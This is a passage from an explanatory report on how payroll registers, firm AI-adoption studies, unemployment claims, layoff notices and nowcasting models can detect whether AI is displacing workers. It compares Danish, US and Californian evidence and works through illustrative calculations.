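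Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the losses shrink the longer graduates have been out of college, and that those who entered the market after ChatGPT's release switch jobs more often. Some apparently accept a poorly matched job and then move to a better one, although the most exposed graduates had not fully recovered by the end of the data.

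The employment result is better evidence for an AI effect than the earnings result. Hill points out that earnings in the most exposed group were already weakening before ChatGPT, so part of the 13% would probably have happened anyway. The choice of exposure score seems to matter less. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, plotted the study's results for individual majors under four exposure measures, and higher exposure went with worse outcomes under all four. McClure also notes that computer-related majors still earn more than most others, which a study of changes does not show.

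These results are compatible with Fairlie and Wu's finding that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026. If the most exposed group contains about a tenth of graduates, a 5-point drop in its employment lowers employment among all graduates by only half a point, which would be hard to detect in a household survey. Some of the loss may not count as unemployment either. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* reports that the decline comes more from fewer young people moving straight into work from outside the labor force than from layoffs.

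Students' choices will make later readings harder to interpret. Gioino reports that undergraduate computer science enrollment fell by 8.4% in the year to spring 2026. When those smaller classes graduate, counts of young programmers will fall even if employers want as many as before. The employment rate of graduates is less affected because it is a share of the number who graduated.

### Danish firms that first used AI in 2023

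None of these US files identifies the employers that adopted AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a September working paper from Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, identifies them through Statistics Denmark's official technology survey, which asks firms about AI. It uses the register of wage payments to track monthly employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023.

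Adopters were larger than other firms and had more staff in exposed occupations, so comparing headcounts directly would mislead. Bonin and colleagues first estimated the path that each firm was on in 2021 and 2022, and then measured how far it strayed:

d(i,t) = log N(i,t) − [a(i) + b(i) × t]

N(i,t) is firm i's employment in month t, and a(i) and b(i) are the starting level and growth rate that fit its earlier employment. The result is the average d among adopters minus the average d among non-adopters in the same detailed industry and month.

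For example, suppose an adopter had 40 employees at the end of 2022 and had been growing by 5% a year. On that path, it would have about 44 two years later. If it still has 40, it is about 9% below its path. If non-adopters in its industry are 3% below their own paths, the gap is about 6 points, even though the adopter's headcount has not fallen.

These are the estimates for late 2025:

| Part of adopters' workforce | Gap relative to non-adopters |
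|---|---|
| All adopters | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents | about −15% |
| Larger adopters | no detectable gap |
| Occupations exposed to AI | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |

The gap for all adopters was 6% after two years. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than departures.

The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below its path, and the workforce grew older. Employment fell most among young university graduates, and wages did not respond. The average also hides differences among small adopters. The fastest-growing ones grew as much as fast-growing non-adopters, while those at or below the median grew less than comparable non-adopters. Large adopters moved employment from exposed occupations to others, but their total headcount stayed on its path.

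This is the closest match so far between a record of AI use and the pattern expected if AI replaces workers. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the pattern, because one business strategy may drive both a firm's AI use and its staffing. Half of the adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable, which suggests that the survey answers did not just reflect enthusiasm for AI.

The method also calls for caution because a growth rate fitted to two years can be too high, especially for small firms, whose employment jumps around, and 2021 and 2022 were years of recovery from the pandemic. If the fitted paths overstated growth by 3 percentage points a year more for adopters than for non-adopters, the gap would be about 3% after one year, 6% after two and 9% after three, even if AI had no effect. The measured gap also widens roughly in a straight line, from 6% to 11%. The close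 fit before 2023 doesn't rule out this error, because the paths were fitted to those same years.

The split by occupation makes it less likely that this kind of error explains the whole result, since something reduced exposed jobs much more than others. But hiring for office and software jobs was unusually strong in 2021 and 2022. The Danish register goes back to 2008, so researchers could test the result by fitting each firm's employment path over a longer period.

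Even if AI is the only reason adopters shrank more than their industry peers, that difference accounts for only about a quarter of the relative fall in employment in exposed industries, according to Bonin and colleagues. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms use AI.

This is a reason for caution about studies of industry exposure. If the same split applied to Tucker's 12%, adoption would explain about 3 points. The split could also understate AI's role, because a firm can lose work to AI without using it. For example, a translation agency that shrinks because its customers start using chatbots would count as a non-adopter if it didn't use AI itself.

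### Why another Danish study finds no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard used the same pay register and found almost no effect from chatbots. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey about chatbot use and employers' chatbot policies. It covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. Total hours did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use relative to those that did not, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%.

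| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports the AI use | Firms | Workers |
| Adopters | Firms that first used AI in 2023 | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 |
| Comparison | Firms that report no AI use | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots |
| Baseline | Each firm's path in 2021–2022 | Each workplace's level in November 2022 |
| Last data | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
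| Employment | 6% behind after two years, 11% by late 2025 | No change, with effects above 2% ruled out |

The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement, because Bonin and colleagues already find a 6% gap at the end of 2024. The comparison groups probably matter more. At workplaces where the employer did nothing about chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work, and 7% used one daily. If those workers' output also rose, comparing the two kinds of workplace would understate the effect.

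Humlum and Vestergaard's average estimates also subtract a separate trend for adopters, fitted to the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT. They acknowledge that this absorbs part of any change that came after its release. Such a trend would most easily absorb a shortfall that grows steadily, like the one Bonin and colleagues report. But the trend can't be the whole explanation, because the month-by-month estimates for workers' earnings omit it and still rule out changes above 3%.

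The sample could also miss job losses. The researchers drew it in June 2024 from workplaces that still employed people in the 11 occupations, so it excluded any small firm that had stopped employing them by then.

Humlum and Vestergaard, however, have better data on how intensively people use AI. Any substitution of AI for workers should be clearest where employers encourage chatbots, pay for a company version and train staff to use it. In those workplaces, 93% of respondents had used a chatbot at work and 28% used one every day, but employment did not change either. Workers mostly used the time they saved on other tasks.

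The two studies agree more closely on how much of the wider decline AI adoption explains. Early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption can have lowered the early-career share of employment by at most 0.33 percentage points at workplaces that encourage chatbots. About 43% of workplaces do so, which gives at most 0.14 points overall. The share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, so adoption explains no more than about a quarter of the fall. Bonin and colleagues estimate that adoption explains about a quarter of the decline in employment in exposed industries. The two figures measure different things, and the first is an upper limit, but both imply that most of the decline has other causes.

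Through the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard's result is more reliable for the average employee in an exposed occupation. It provides little evidence about 2025, when the gap in the other study nearly doubled, and the effect on small firms is still uncertain. Applying both methods to the same workplaces through 2025 would resolve much of the disagreement.

The one change in the register was that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since November 2022. By December 2024, they were also working more hours in their newest occupation than non-users, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. Users who switched moved most often into IT support and office work, where newcomers don't need a license and can choose their own tools. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change jobs for better pay, so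 this is weak evidence that the chatbot raised their earnings. But it does show why we can't tell from a fall in one occupation's headcount whether the people who left it are worse off.

### The opposite result from Ramp and Revelio

The 10% growth figure mentioned earlier comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, in which Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio Labs' headcounts for 21,559 US firms. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, and Revelio builds employment histories from public online profiles. Each of the three economists works for Ramp or Revelio.

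The study counts a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI vendors at least $100. It ranks adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third spent about $34 per employee a month, and the rest about $3. The study estimates that over the following two years, headcount at the heavy spenders was on average 10.2% higher than it would otherwise have been, and entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. The lighter spenders showed no significant change.

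The result that *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) presented as good news for young people covers a small group of workers. The 1,664 heavy spenders had about 27 employees each, on average, and the 3,969 lighter spenders about 193, so heavy spenders employed only about 5% of adopters' workers. If we weight the two estimates by employment, the gain at the heavy spenders (10.2%) and the small, insignificant loss at the others (0.6%) cancel out almost exactly.

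The gains are also concentrated by industry. Only the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, shows a statistically significant gain of its own.

The size of the estimated gap is another reason to doubt that AI caused it. The gap reaches about 32% after eighteen months, but the heavy spenders initially spent about $400 per employee a year on AI, or 0.3% of their average salary. Their spending rose later, and a cheap tool can be very useful, but it seems more likely that these firms were about to grow anyway.

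Revelio's headcounts also come from online profiles rather than wage records, so they depend on people keeping those profiles up to date. Revelio adjusts for differences in coverage, but a newly hired programmer is more likely to have a profile than a newly hired cleaner.

### Which firms adopt first

Growing firms may adopt AI first because they have more money for new tools, are already changing how they work, and are short of staff. In the Ramp data, the median adopter had grown by 6.0% in the year before it adopted, compared with 1.6% for firms that never did. If both kept growing at those rates for two years, adopters would end up about 9% ahead (1.06²/1.016² = 1.09) even if AI did nothing, a gap nearly as large as the headline effect.

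Kharazian and colleagues compare firms that adopted AI with firms that had not yet adopted it but later did. The later adopters had been growing at a similar rate, and using them as the comparison group removes lasting differences between firms that buy AI and firms that don't. It can't remove differences in timing, since a startup that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit staff in the same quarter. About a third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of the others. The heavy spenders' headcount also differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months before adoption that the economists checked.

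Early adopters also differ from other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the entire gap existed before chatbots did.

Growth may matter less to adoption in Denmark than among Ramp's customers. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked surveys of Danish firms to registers and found that size, digital infrastructure and an educated workforce predict adoption better than firm performance does. Humlum and Vestergaard found that observable firm characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, which makes their non-adopters a more natural comparison group.

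Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering 285,000 US firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at these firms fell sharply relative to other firms from early 2023, mainly through slower hiring, while senior employment kept rising. Such an advertisement shows serious intent, but this measure misses firms that adopt AI without creating a special post. The fall also begins very early again, within months of ChatGPT's release.

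In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues found that AI raised labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment. They assigned each EU firm the adoption rate of comparable US firms as an instrument, a source of variation in adoption that the firm doesn't control. This way, a good year for a Dutch manufacturer could not make it look like an early adopter. The instrument works only if nothing else links the two groups, and a worldwide boom in an industry would raise both adoption and employment in the US and the EU.

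| Study | How it handles selection | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | Compares each firm with its own earlier path | A path fitted to two unusual years |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Compares changes at similar workplaces since November 2022 | Chatbot use in the comparison group |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Compares adopters with later adopters | Firms that buy AI when they are about to expand |
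| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Compares junior with senior staff, and adopters with others | A general freeze on junior hiring at technology-minded firms |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Predicts adoption from US firms | Shocks that hit an industry in both places |

The frequency of the data matters as much as the comparison. Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same firms' annual accounts, the type of data most adoption studies use. The margin of error ran from roughly −8% to +5%, too wide to show any of the effects they found in the monthly register. A study that finds no effect in annual accounts may therefore have data too imprecise to detect one.

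### Other countries with monthly records

Several other European countries collect pay data every month. British employers report to the tax authority whenever they pay staff, and the Office for National Statistics uses these reports to publish monthly payroll counts by age and industry, but the reports have no occupation code. Norway's monthly employer reports include occupation. Sweden has collected individual pay every month since 2019 but takes occupations from a separate source.

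Most of these countries lack a good record of when each firm began to use AI. Bonin and colleagues explain that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped the AI questions from its standard technology survey in 2022, but that Denmark kept asking them. Elsewhere in Europe, a firm that reported using AI in 2023 could have started that year or the year before.

New surveys can't easily fill the gap. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues argue that by then the firms still not using it were too unusual to serve as a comparison group. Dated records of payments to AI vendors could fill part of the gap if statistics offices could link them to the pay registers. Ramp's records show that this kind of data can identify the month when a firm's sustained spending on AI began.

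## What unemployment claims and layoff notices show

Payroll and wage records show when someone leaves an employer but usually not why. Unemployment claims narrow down the reason, because states pay benefits mainly to people who lost a job through no fault of their own. If AI leads employers to lay off staff rather than just hire fewer people, the layoffs should appear in claims within weeks.

### From a layoff to a published figure

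Suppose a large California insurer lays off a claims analyst and several hundred colleagues on September 1, 2026. These are the records that follow in this invented case:

| Date | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| July 3 | Last day for the insurer to give 60 days' notice | Layoff notice |
| September 2 | The analyst applies for benefits and picks an occupation | Initial claim |
| September 13–19 | The analyst, still out of work, claims another week | Continued claim |
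| October 15 | California publishes its September claims by AI exposure | State tracker |
| October 20 | The state's September report is due in Washington | Federal table |

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that to qualify for unemployment insurance, a worker must have earned enough over a long enough period, generally 12 months, and must be looking for work. California pays up to half of a worker's previous weekly earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. The cap is about 26% of the old pay for an analyst who earned $90,000 a year and 16% for a programmer who earned $150,000, so the programmer has less reason to apply.

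The analyst chooses an occupation from California's list, and the state's Employment Development Department does not verify the choice. The state assigns each claim to the month in which the week of filing ends, so a claim filed on Wednesday, September 30 would count toward October.

### Initial and continued claims

An initial claim usually marks the start of a period out of work. California also counts a claim as initial when someone goes back to work, skips at least one week of benefits and then reopens the old claim within the year. A construction worker with two gaps between projects can therefore account for two initial claims in one year. This is one reason claims from low-exposure occupations swing so much with the seasons.

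A continued claim is a request for another week of benefits. If the number of people claiming is steady, it roughly equals the number who start each week multiplied by the average number of weeks they stay on benefits. With 10,000 new claimants a week and an average stay of 15 weeks, 150,000 people are claiming at any time. If the average stay rises to 20 weeks, the total rises to 200,000 with no increase in layoffs.

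Continued claims can pick up weak hiring, which initial claims miss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that workers aged 35 and older are hit hardest. But people drop out of the count when their benefits run out. Equitable Growth notes that Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for at most 12 weeks and Massachusetts for up to 30, so a job search of the same length can be counted in one state but not in another.

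### The federal tables by occupation

Every month, each state sends the US Labor Department a form called ETA 203, which breaks down people on regular state benefits by age, industry, occupation and a few other characteristics. In its *UI Report Handbook No. 401* (2017), the department tells states to count continued claims from a single week, chosen to match the Current Population Survey.

The form has only 22 civilian occupation groups. One of them, office and administrative support, combines correspondence clerks, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, with postal mail sorters, who are among the least exposed. The form also reports age and occupation separately, so it can't show how many young programmers are claiming unemployment benefits.

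States are supposed to explain any category with more than 5% of its information missing, but the gaps can be far larger. The State of Oregon's *Characteristics of the Insured Unemployed* (2021) lists 25,706 claimants without an occupation in September 2021, almost ten times the number in office and administrative support. That was during the pandemic, when agencies were overloaded, but a national trend could still change just because a state got better at recording occupations.

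Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used these tables for 2010 to 2020 to ask whether exposure scores predict who ends up on benefits. They defined unemployment risk as

risk = claimants / (claimants + people employed)

for each occupation group, state and month. If 2,000 of a state's computer and mathematical workers are claiming benefits and 98,000 have jobs, the risk is 2%. The employment figure comes from an annual survey, so the risk can be slightly off in an occupation that is growing or shrinking quickly.

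No single exposure score explained more than 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk, and twelve scores combined explained 29.8%. A model using education, skills, season, year and state explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5%. The researchers take this gain as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The scores don't change over time, and with only 22 occupation groups, a dozen scores can come close to identifying each group. Part of the gain may therefore reflect lasting differences between groups, such as builders claiming benefits more often than lawyers. The data also end before employers had modern language models. In the combined model, occupations with higher language-model scores had lower unemployment risk.

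The study makes a more convincing case for tracking unemployment claims alongside headcounts. An occupation's share of employment in a state was barely correlated with its unemployment risk (−0.13). Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, employment and unemployment risk rose together.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, extended the data to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations normally face a 20% to 80% lower risk of unemployment than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Risk in the most exposed groups then leveled off instead of continuing to rise as AI spread.

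The researchers also tested whether the advantage shrank when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Exposed occupations appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release, but this extra effect was no longer significant once the model included interest rates. Interest rates and AI use rose over much of the same period, so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. However, AI can't explain a rise that began before most employers had heard of ChatGPT.

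These results are strong evidence against a large national wave of AI layoffs through 2025, but much weaker evidence about particular occupations or places. The researchers found that the risk for computer and mathematical workers in Alaska, California and Washington increased after ChatGPT's release, and they say timing alone can't rule out AI as a cause there. California is one of four states that account for most of the missing occupation data, so its own records are a better source.

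### California's tracker

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker sorts initial claims by both beta and the share of Claude use. Hyman and colleagues smooth the series with a three-month average and omit March 2020 to January 2022 because pandemic claims would dwarf the rest of the series.

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims from high-, moderate- and low-exposure occupations moved roughly in parallel after ChatGPT's release. The newer measure of realized exposure gave the same result. Stricter definitions of high exposure, down to the top 1%, produced larger spikes but similar trends.

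Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017 to 2019. Hyman and colleagues do not consider the increase statistically significant. At the volume of claims in mid-2026, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is about 4,300 claims a month. If more Californians now work in exposed occupations, as happened in Britain between 2017 and 2023–24, some of that increase would be expected without any AI layoffs. Dividing claims by employment in each group, as the studies of federal data do, would show whether exposed workers have become more likely to lose their jobs.

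The increases are clearer in three parts of the data:

- **College graduates.** Claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were still about 16,000. Claims from graduates in low-exposure occupations rose less.
- **The San Francisco Bay Area.** Claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state.
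- **Technology industries.** Claims from exposed occupations rose sharply in 2023 in both information and professional services. They then remained high in professional services, which includes many software developers.

The size of the increase among graduates depends on the base month. Claims vary widely by season, so part of any difference between November and July is seasonal. Graduates' claims in May 2026 were about 23% above those in November 2022, but this comparison also spans different seasons. Hyman and colleagues find that the gap between exposed and less exposed graduates was already changing before ChatGPT's release, which makes it harder to attribute the change to AI.

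The Bay Area comparison is stronger. Claims by highly exposed workers followed similar paths in the Bay Area and elsewhere in California before ChatGPT's release, then diverged. But this method gives one number for each place and month, with no margin of error, so it can't show how much of the gap might be chance. The average exposure of Bay Area claims also began to rise several months before the release.

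In highly exposed occupations, unemployment claims rose by similar proportions at every age from 25 to 65, whereas in the payroll data the youngest workers fared worst. The two sources can differ because claims data mostly miss graduates whom no employer hires, since they have no job to lose and usually no right to benefits. The tracker's charts also leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few of them for a reliable trend, so they omit most of the age group with the largest payroll decline.

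### The latest monthly figures

The newest release of the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), from November 12, covers October 2026. It reports that the three-month average of claims from occupations with high potential exposure fell by 1.3%, from about 50,500 to 49,800. On the measure based on Claude use, the average fell by 2.0%, from about 65,800 to 64,500. The lab considers both changes within the normal range.

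These figures are seasonally adjusted, but the levels in September's release were not. That month, the unadjusted average for high potential exposure fell by 4.4%, while the lab reported a modest increase after seasonal adjustment. Someone comparing unadjusted figures would have seen a clear improvement in a month when claims were slightly worse than usual for the time of year. Late and amended claims can also change the figures for earlier months, so small monthly movements are weak evidence on their own.

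### A test on six layoffs

To check whether AI layoffs show up in claims at all, Hyman and colleagues chose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took each layoff's planned date from the notice the employer filed with the state, then counted claims from the employer's former staff in the weeks before and after.

Before the layoffs, workers from the six employers filed a total of about 100 claims a week, which is ordinary turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks. Workers in highly exposed occupations filed a disproportionate share. After subtracting normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58% of affected employees filed within ten weeks.

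The test shows that many white-collar workers file claims and choose occupation codes that put them in the expected exposure group. But the researchers already knew which employers to look at and when. A monitoring system would have to detect the same people among tens of thousands of other claimants. The test also relies on the employers' explanation. Claims would have jumped in the same way if the six firms had been cutting costs and using AI as an excuse.

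### How many layoffs the tracker could miss

Claims from bachelor's graduates in highly exposed occupations run at about 16,000 a month. A 10% rise is 1,600 claims. If 58% of laid-off workers file, employers must lay off about 2,760 more people a month to produce it (1,600/0.58). The number is larger if fewer people file:

| Share of laid-off workers who file | Extra layoffs a month for a 10% rise in claims |
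|---|---|
| 58% | 2,760 |
| 40% | 4,000 |
| 25% | 6,400 |

The three-month average makes a short burst of claims harder to see. If 1,600 extra claims arrive in a single month, the average rises by only about 3%. It rises by the full 10% only if the extra layoffs continue for three months, which would mean about 8,280 people laid off at a 58% filing rate. Even that rise might go unnoticed, because the whole statewide high-exposure series moved by 4.4% in September before seasonal adjustment, and a subgroup is usually more volatile.

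Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies themselves attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or almost 5,000 a month nationwide. If a third of those laid off were graduates in California, which is a generous assumption, they would file fewer than 1,000 claims a month at the 58% rate, or about 6% of the graduate series. At the same rate, all 5,000 would add around 0.3% to national initial claims, which have been 200,000 to 250,000 a week.

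The lack of a statewide surge is good evidence that AI has not caused tens of thousands of extra layoffs a month in California, but it does not rule out several thousand.

Layoffs could also come late. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the substitution will show up in unemployment claims long after it became possible, when claims from other workers are rising too.

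The share of unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI can fall during a recession even if AI is causing job losses in them. Suppose claims in these occupations rise by 60%, from 51,000 to 81,600, while all other claims double from 119,000 to 238,000. The high-exposure share falls from 30% to about 26%, even if AI caused many of the extra 30,600 claims.

### People who never file

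Munis (2026), in *AI job disruption is here*, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75% of unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022. This is consistent with the 58% filing rate in California, which covers only people who lost jobs in mass layoffs at large employers. Unemployed people also include those who quit, were dismissed for misconduct or had not worked for long. Equitable Growth describes the 75% as a share of "potentially eligible" people, which makes it sound as if most of them gave up benefits they could have had. But Munis reports that 55% of those who didn't apply thought they were ineligible, and many were probably right.

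Among people who did not apply for unemployment benefits, 17% expected to start a new job soon, as an experienced programmer might after losing a job to a coding tool. But the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez told Munis that people with more education and higher earnings are much more likely to apply. Claims may therefore capture a larger share of layoffs in office jobs exposed to AI than in warehouses or restaurants.

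Employers also have a reason to contest claims, because most states raise an employer's taxes when former staff claim benefits. According to Hertel-Fernandez, a quarter of applicants report that their employer tried to contest the claim. Only about 55% of applicants receive benefits. If employers contested more claims, word might spread and fewer people would apply, so claims could fall even if layoffs didn't.

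Freelancers and new graduates usually can't file for unemployment benefits, so both groups could lose a lot of work to AI without raising the number of claims.

### Layoff notices

Layoff notices are the only records in this chain that come before the layoff. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires most employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A mass layoff generally means 500 or more people at one site, or 50 or more if they make up at least a third of its staff. In the insurer's case, the notice was due 104 days before the tracker's September figures came out.

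Layoff notices come earlier than claims, but they miss some layoffs. An employer that dismisses 20 people at one office, or spreads a larger cut over many months, may not have to give notice. Small firms are exempt, and in Denmark the employment shortfall among firms that adopted AI was concentrated in those with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents. Employers can also postpone or shrink a layoff after announcing it. Notices are most useful for dating a known layoff, as Hyman and colleagues used them, or for predicting a rise in claims a few weeks ahead.

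Layoff notices normally don't give a reliable reason for the layoffs. To collect this information, New York State added a checkbox to its form in March 2025 for employers whose layoffs were due to technological innovation or automation. Employers who tick it must name the technology, such as AI or robots, but no employer ticked it in 2025.

Automation probably played a part in at least one large New York layoff that year. Employers gain nothing by ticking the automation box, and doing so could bring questions from unions, reporters and legislators. They may also not know whether automation was a cause. If a bank reorganizes its back office, buys AI software and loses a client in the same quarter, its managers could reasonably call the resulting layoffs a restructuring.

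### When employers blame AI

Companies speak more freely about AI to investors. Goldman's count of 208,000 AI layoffs comes from such public statements, and International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) describes them as announced cuts. An announcement can include jobs abroad, vacant posts the company will not fill and people it expects to leave on their own, none of which produces an unemployment claim in the United States.

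The monthly figures are also erratic. Wilkins reports about 1,200 AI-attributed layoffs for October 2026, roughly a quarter of the average since May 2023. In the same analysis, Goldman strategist Sarah Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labor market had become "increasingly visible in recent months". Both can be true if a few very large announcements make up most of the total, but then the monthly count is a poor guide to whether substitution is speeding up.

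Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A firm that cuts staff because sales are weak can present the cuts as the result of a successful investment in AI. Frank and colleagues call this "AI washing" in their 2026 study, and warn that such statements and research that dates AI's effects from ChatGPT's release can reinforce each other. Wilkins adds that evidence of productivity gains is scarce, and cites a report by the analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. The longer hours are weak evidence against substitution, though, because the remaining staff may be covering for colleagues who have left.

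The New York checkbox and the Goldman count err in opposite directions, so neither gives a usable estimate of how many layoffs AI caused. They are more useful for choosing which employers to investigate. Researchers could match each announcement to the employer's wage records and job postings to see whether the cuts fell on occupations exposed to AI and whether the firm later hired people to do the same work. A firm that rehires for those jobs within a year probably either didn't replace the workers with AI or tried to and failed.

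In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, along with any hires, retraining and unfilled posts that resulted from it.

The count of unfilled posts would be the most valuable part, because cuts in hiring don't appear in unemployment claims or layoff notices. It would also be the hardest to verify, because an employer that reports 200 unfilled posts is estimating how many people it would have hired without AI, while a layoff affects a particular person on a particular date.

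## How nowcasting turns the records into an alarm

The Labor Department publishes initial claims five days after the week ends, ADP's monthly tracker takes about three weeks, and the linked wage files take four to six months. Nowcasting uses the early series to estimate the current value of a statistic before it is published. According to *Aggregating Google Trends* (2017), economists have nowcast jobless claims since at least 2009, when Choi and Varian used Google searches about jobs to predict them.

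A nowcast becomes an alarm when someone adds a rule for deciding when the estimate has moved far enough to matter. This works fairly well for the whole country but much less well for any single one of 700 occupations.

### Estimating a monthly figure from weekly ones

The simplest tool is a mixed-frequency regression, which predicts a monthly figure from weekly ones:

y(m) = a + b × [w₁x(m,1) + w₂x(m,2) + w₃x(m,3) + w₄x(m,4)] + e

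y(m) is the monthly figure, x(m,1) to x(m,4) are the weekly readings, and e is the part of y(m) the regression doesn't explain. The weights w add up to 1, and past data determine a, b and the weights.

Suppose a model predicts the monthly change in the unemployment rate from weekly initial claims, giving the four weeks of the month weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Suppose also that, in past data, unemployment rises by 0.002 percentage points for every thousand claims above a weighted average of 220,000. The model updates its estimate each week, before the official figure appears, using the readings so far with their weights scaled up to 100%. If claims run at 215,000, 225,000, 240,000 and 260,000, it predicts almost no change after two weeks, a rise of 0.02 points after three, and a rise of 0.045 points after four.

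Yi, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*, built a more elaborate regression to estimate the current week's claims before their release:

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ z(t−j) + Σ δⱼ s(t−j) + Σ βᵢ x(i,t)

The model splits each of the past 52 weeks of claims into a seasonal part, s, and the rest, z. The x terms are the current week's Google search volumes for 25 phrases such as "unemployment office". The model re-estimates all 129 coefficients every week from only 156 weeks of data, so it uses a penalty that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. It also gives recent weeks more weight, so a reading from a year ago counts a little less than half as much as a current one.

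These are the typical (root mean square) errors in the estimate of current-week claims:

| Period | Assume the same as last week | PRISM without searches | PRISM with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | 50,600 | 32,700 | 24,900 |
| 2017–2019 | 27,900 | 15,400 | 13,900 |

Search data reduced the error by 24% in the first period but only 10% in the second. Part of the early gain may come from hindsight, because the 25 search phrases came from a list that Google generated in January 2018, which a forecaster in 2007 could not have used. Search data also helped much more with the current week than with later ones. For claims three weeks ahead in 2017 to 2019, it reduced the error by less than 2%.

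Search data vary between downloads because Google draws a fresh sample of searches for each request, so *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) recommends averaging many downloads of the same query. People also change what they search for, which contributed to the failure of Google Flu Trends.

### Combining two noisy measures

A dynamic factor model starts from the idea that several series are imperfect measures of the same hidden quantity. In its smallest form it has two equations:

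x(i,t) = λ(i) × f(t) + e(i,t)

f(t) = c + ρ × f(t−1) + u(t)

The hidden quantity, f, changes gradually from month to month. Each published series, x, equals f multiplied by λ, plus its own error, e.

Cajner, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve applied this model to US private payrolls in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources* (2022). The hidden quantity is the true monthly change in jobs. The two measures of it are the official payroll survey and an index that the economists built from ADP's records.

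The estimate updates through a procedure called the Kalman filter. When a new reading arrives, the estimate moves part of the way toward it:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the reading's error. An uncertain estimate therefore moves a long way toward a precise reading, and a precise estimate hardly moves toward a noisy one. Here is an invented month, using the error sizes and persistence that Cajner and colleagues estimated:

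| What has arrived | Reading | K | Estimated job growth | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| ADP index | 40,000 | 0.54 | 67,500 | 48,000 |
| Official survey | 20,000 | 0.36 | 50,300 | 38,000 |

The official survey has a smaller K only because it arrives second, when the estimate is already more precise. Together, the two sources should get almost equal weight, 49% for ADP and 51% for the survey. The combined estimate for past months, which can also use later readings, has a standard error of about 34,000 jobs, compared with 65,000 for the survey alone. When Cajner and colleagues replaced the ADP index with the household survey, the household survey got a weight of only 4%.

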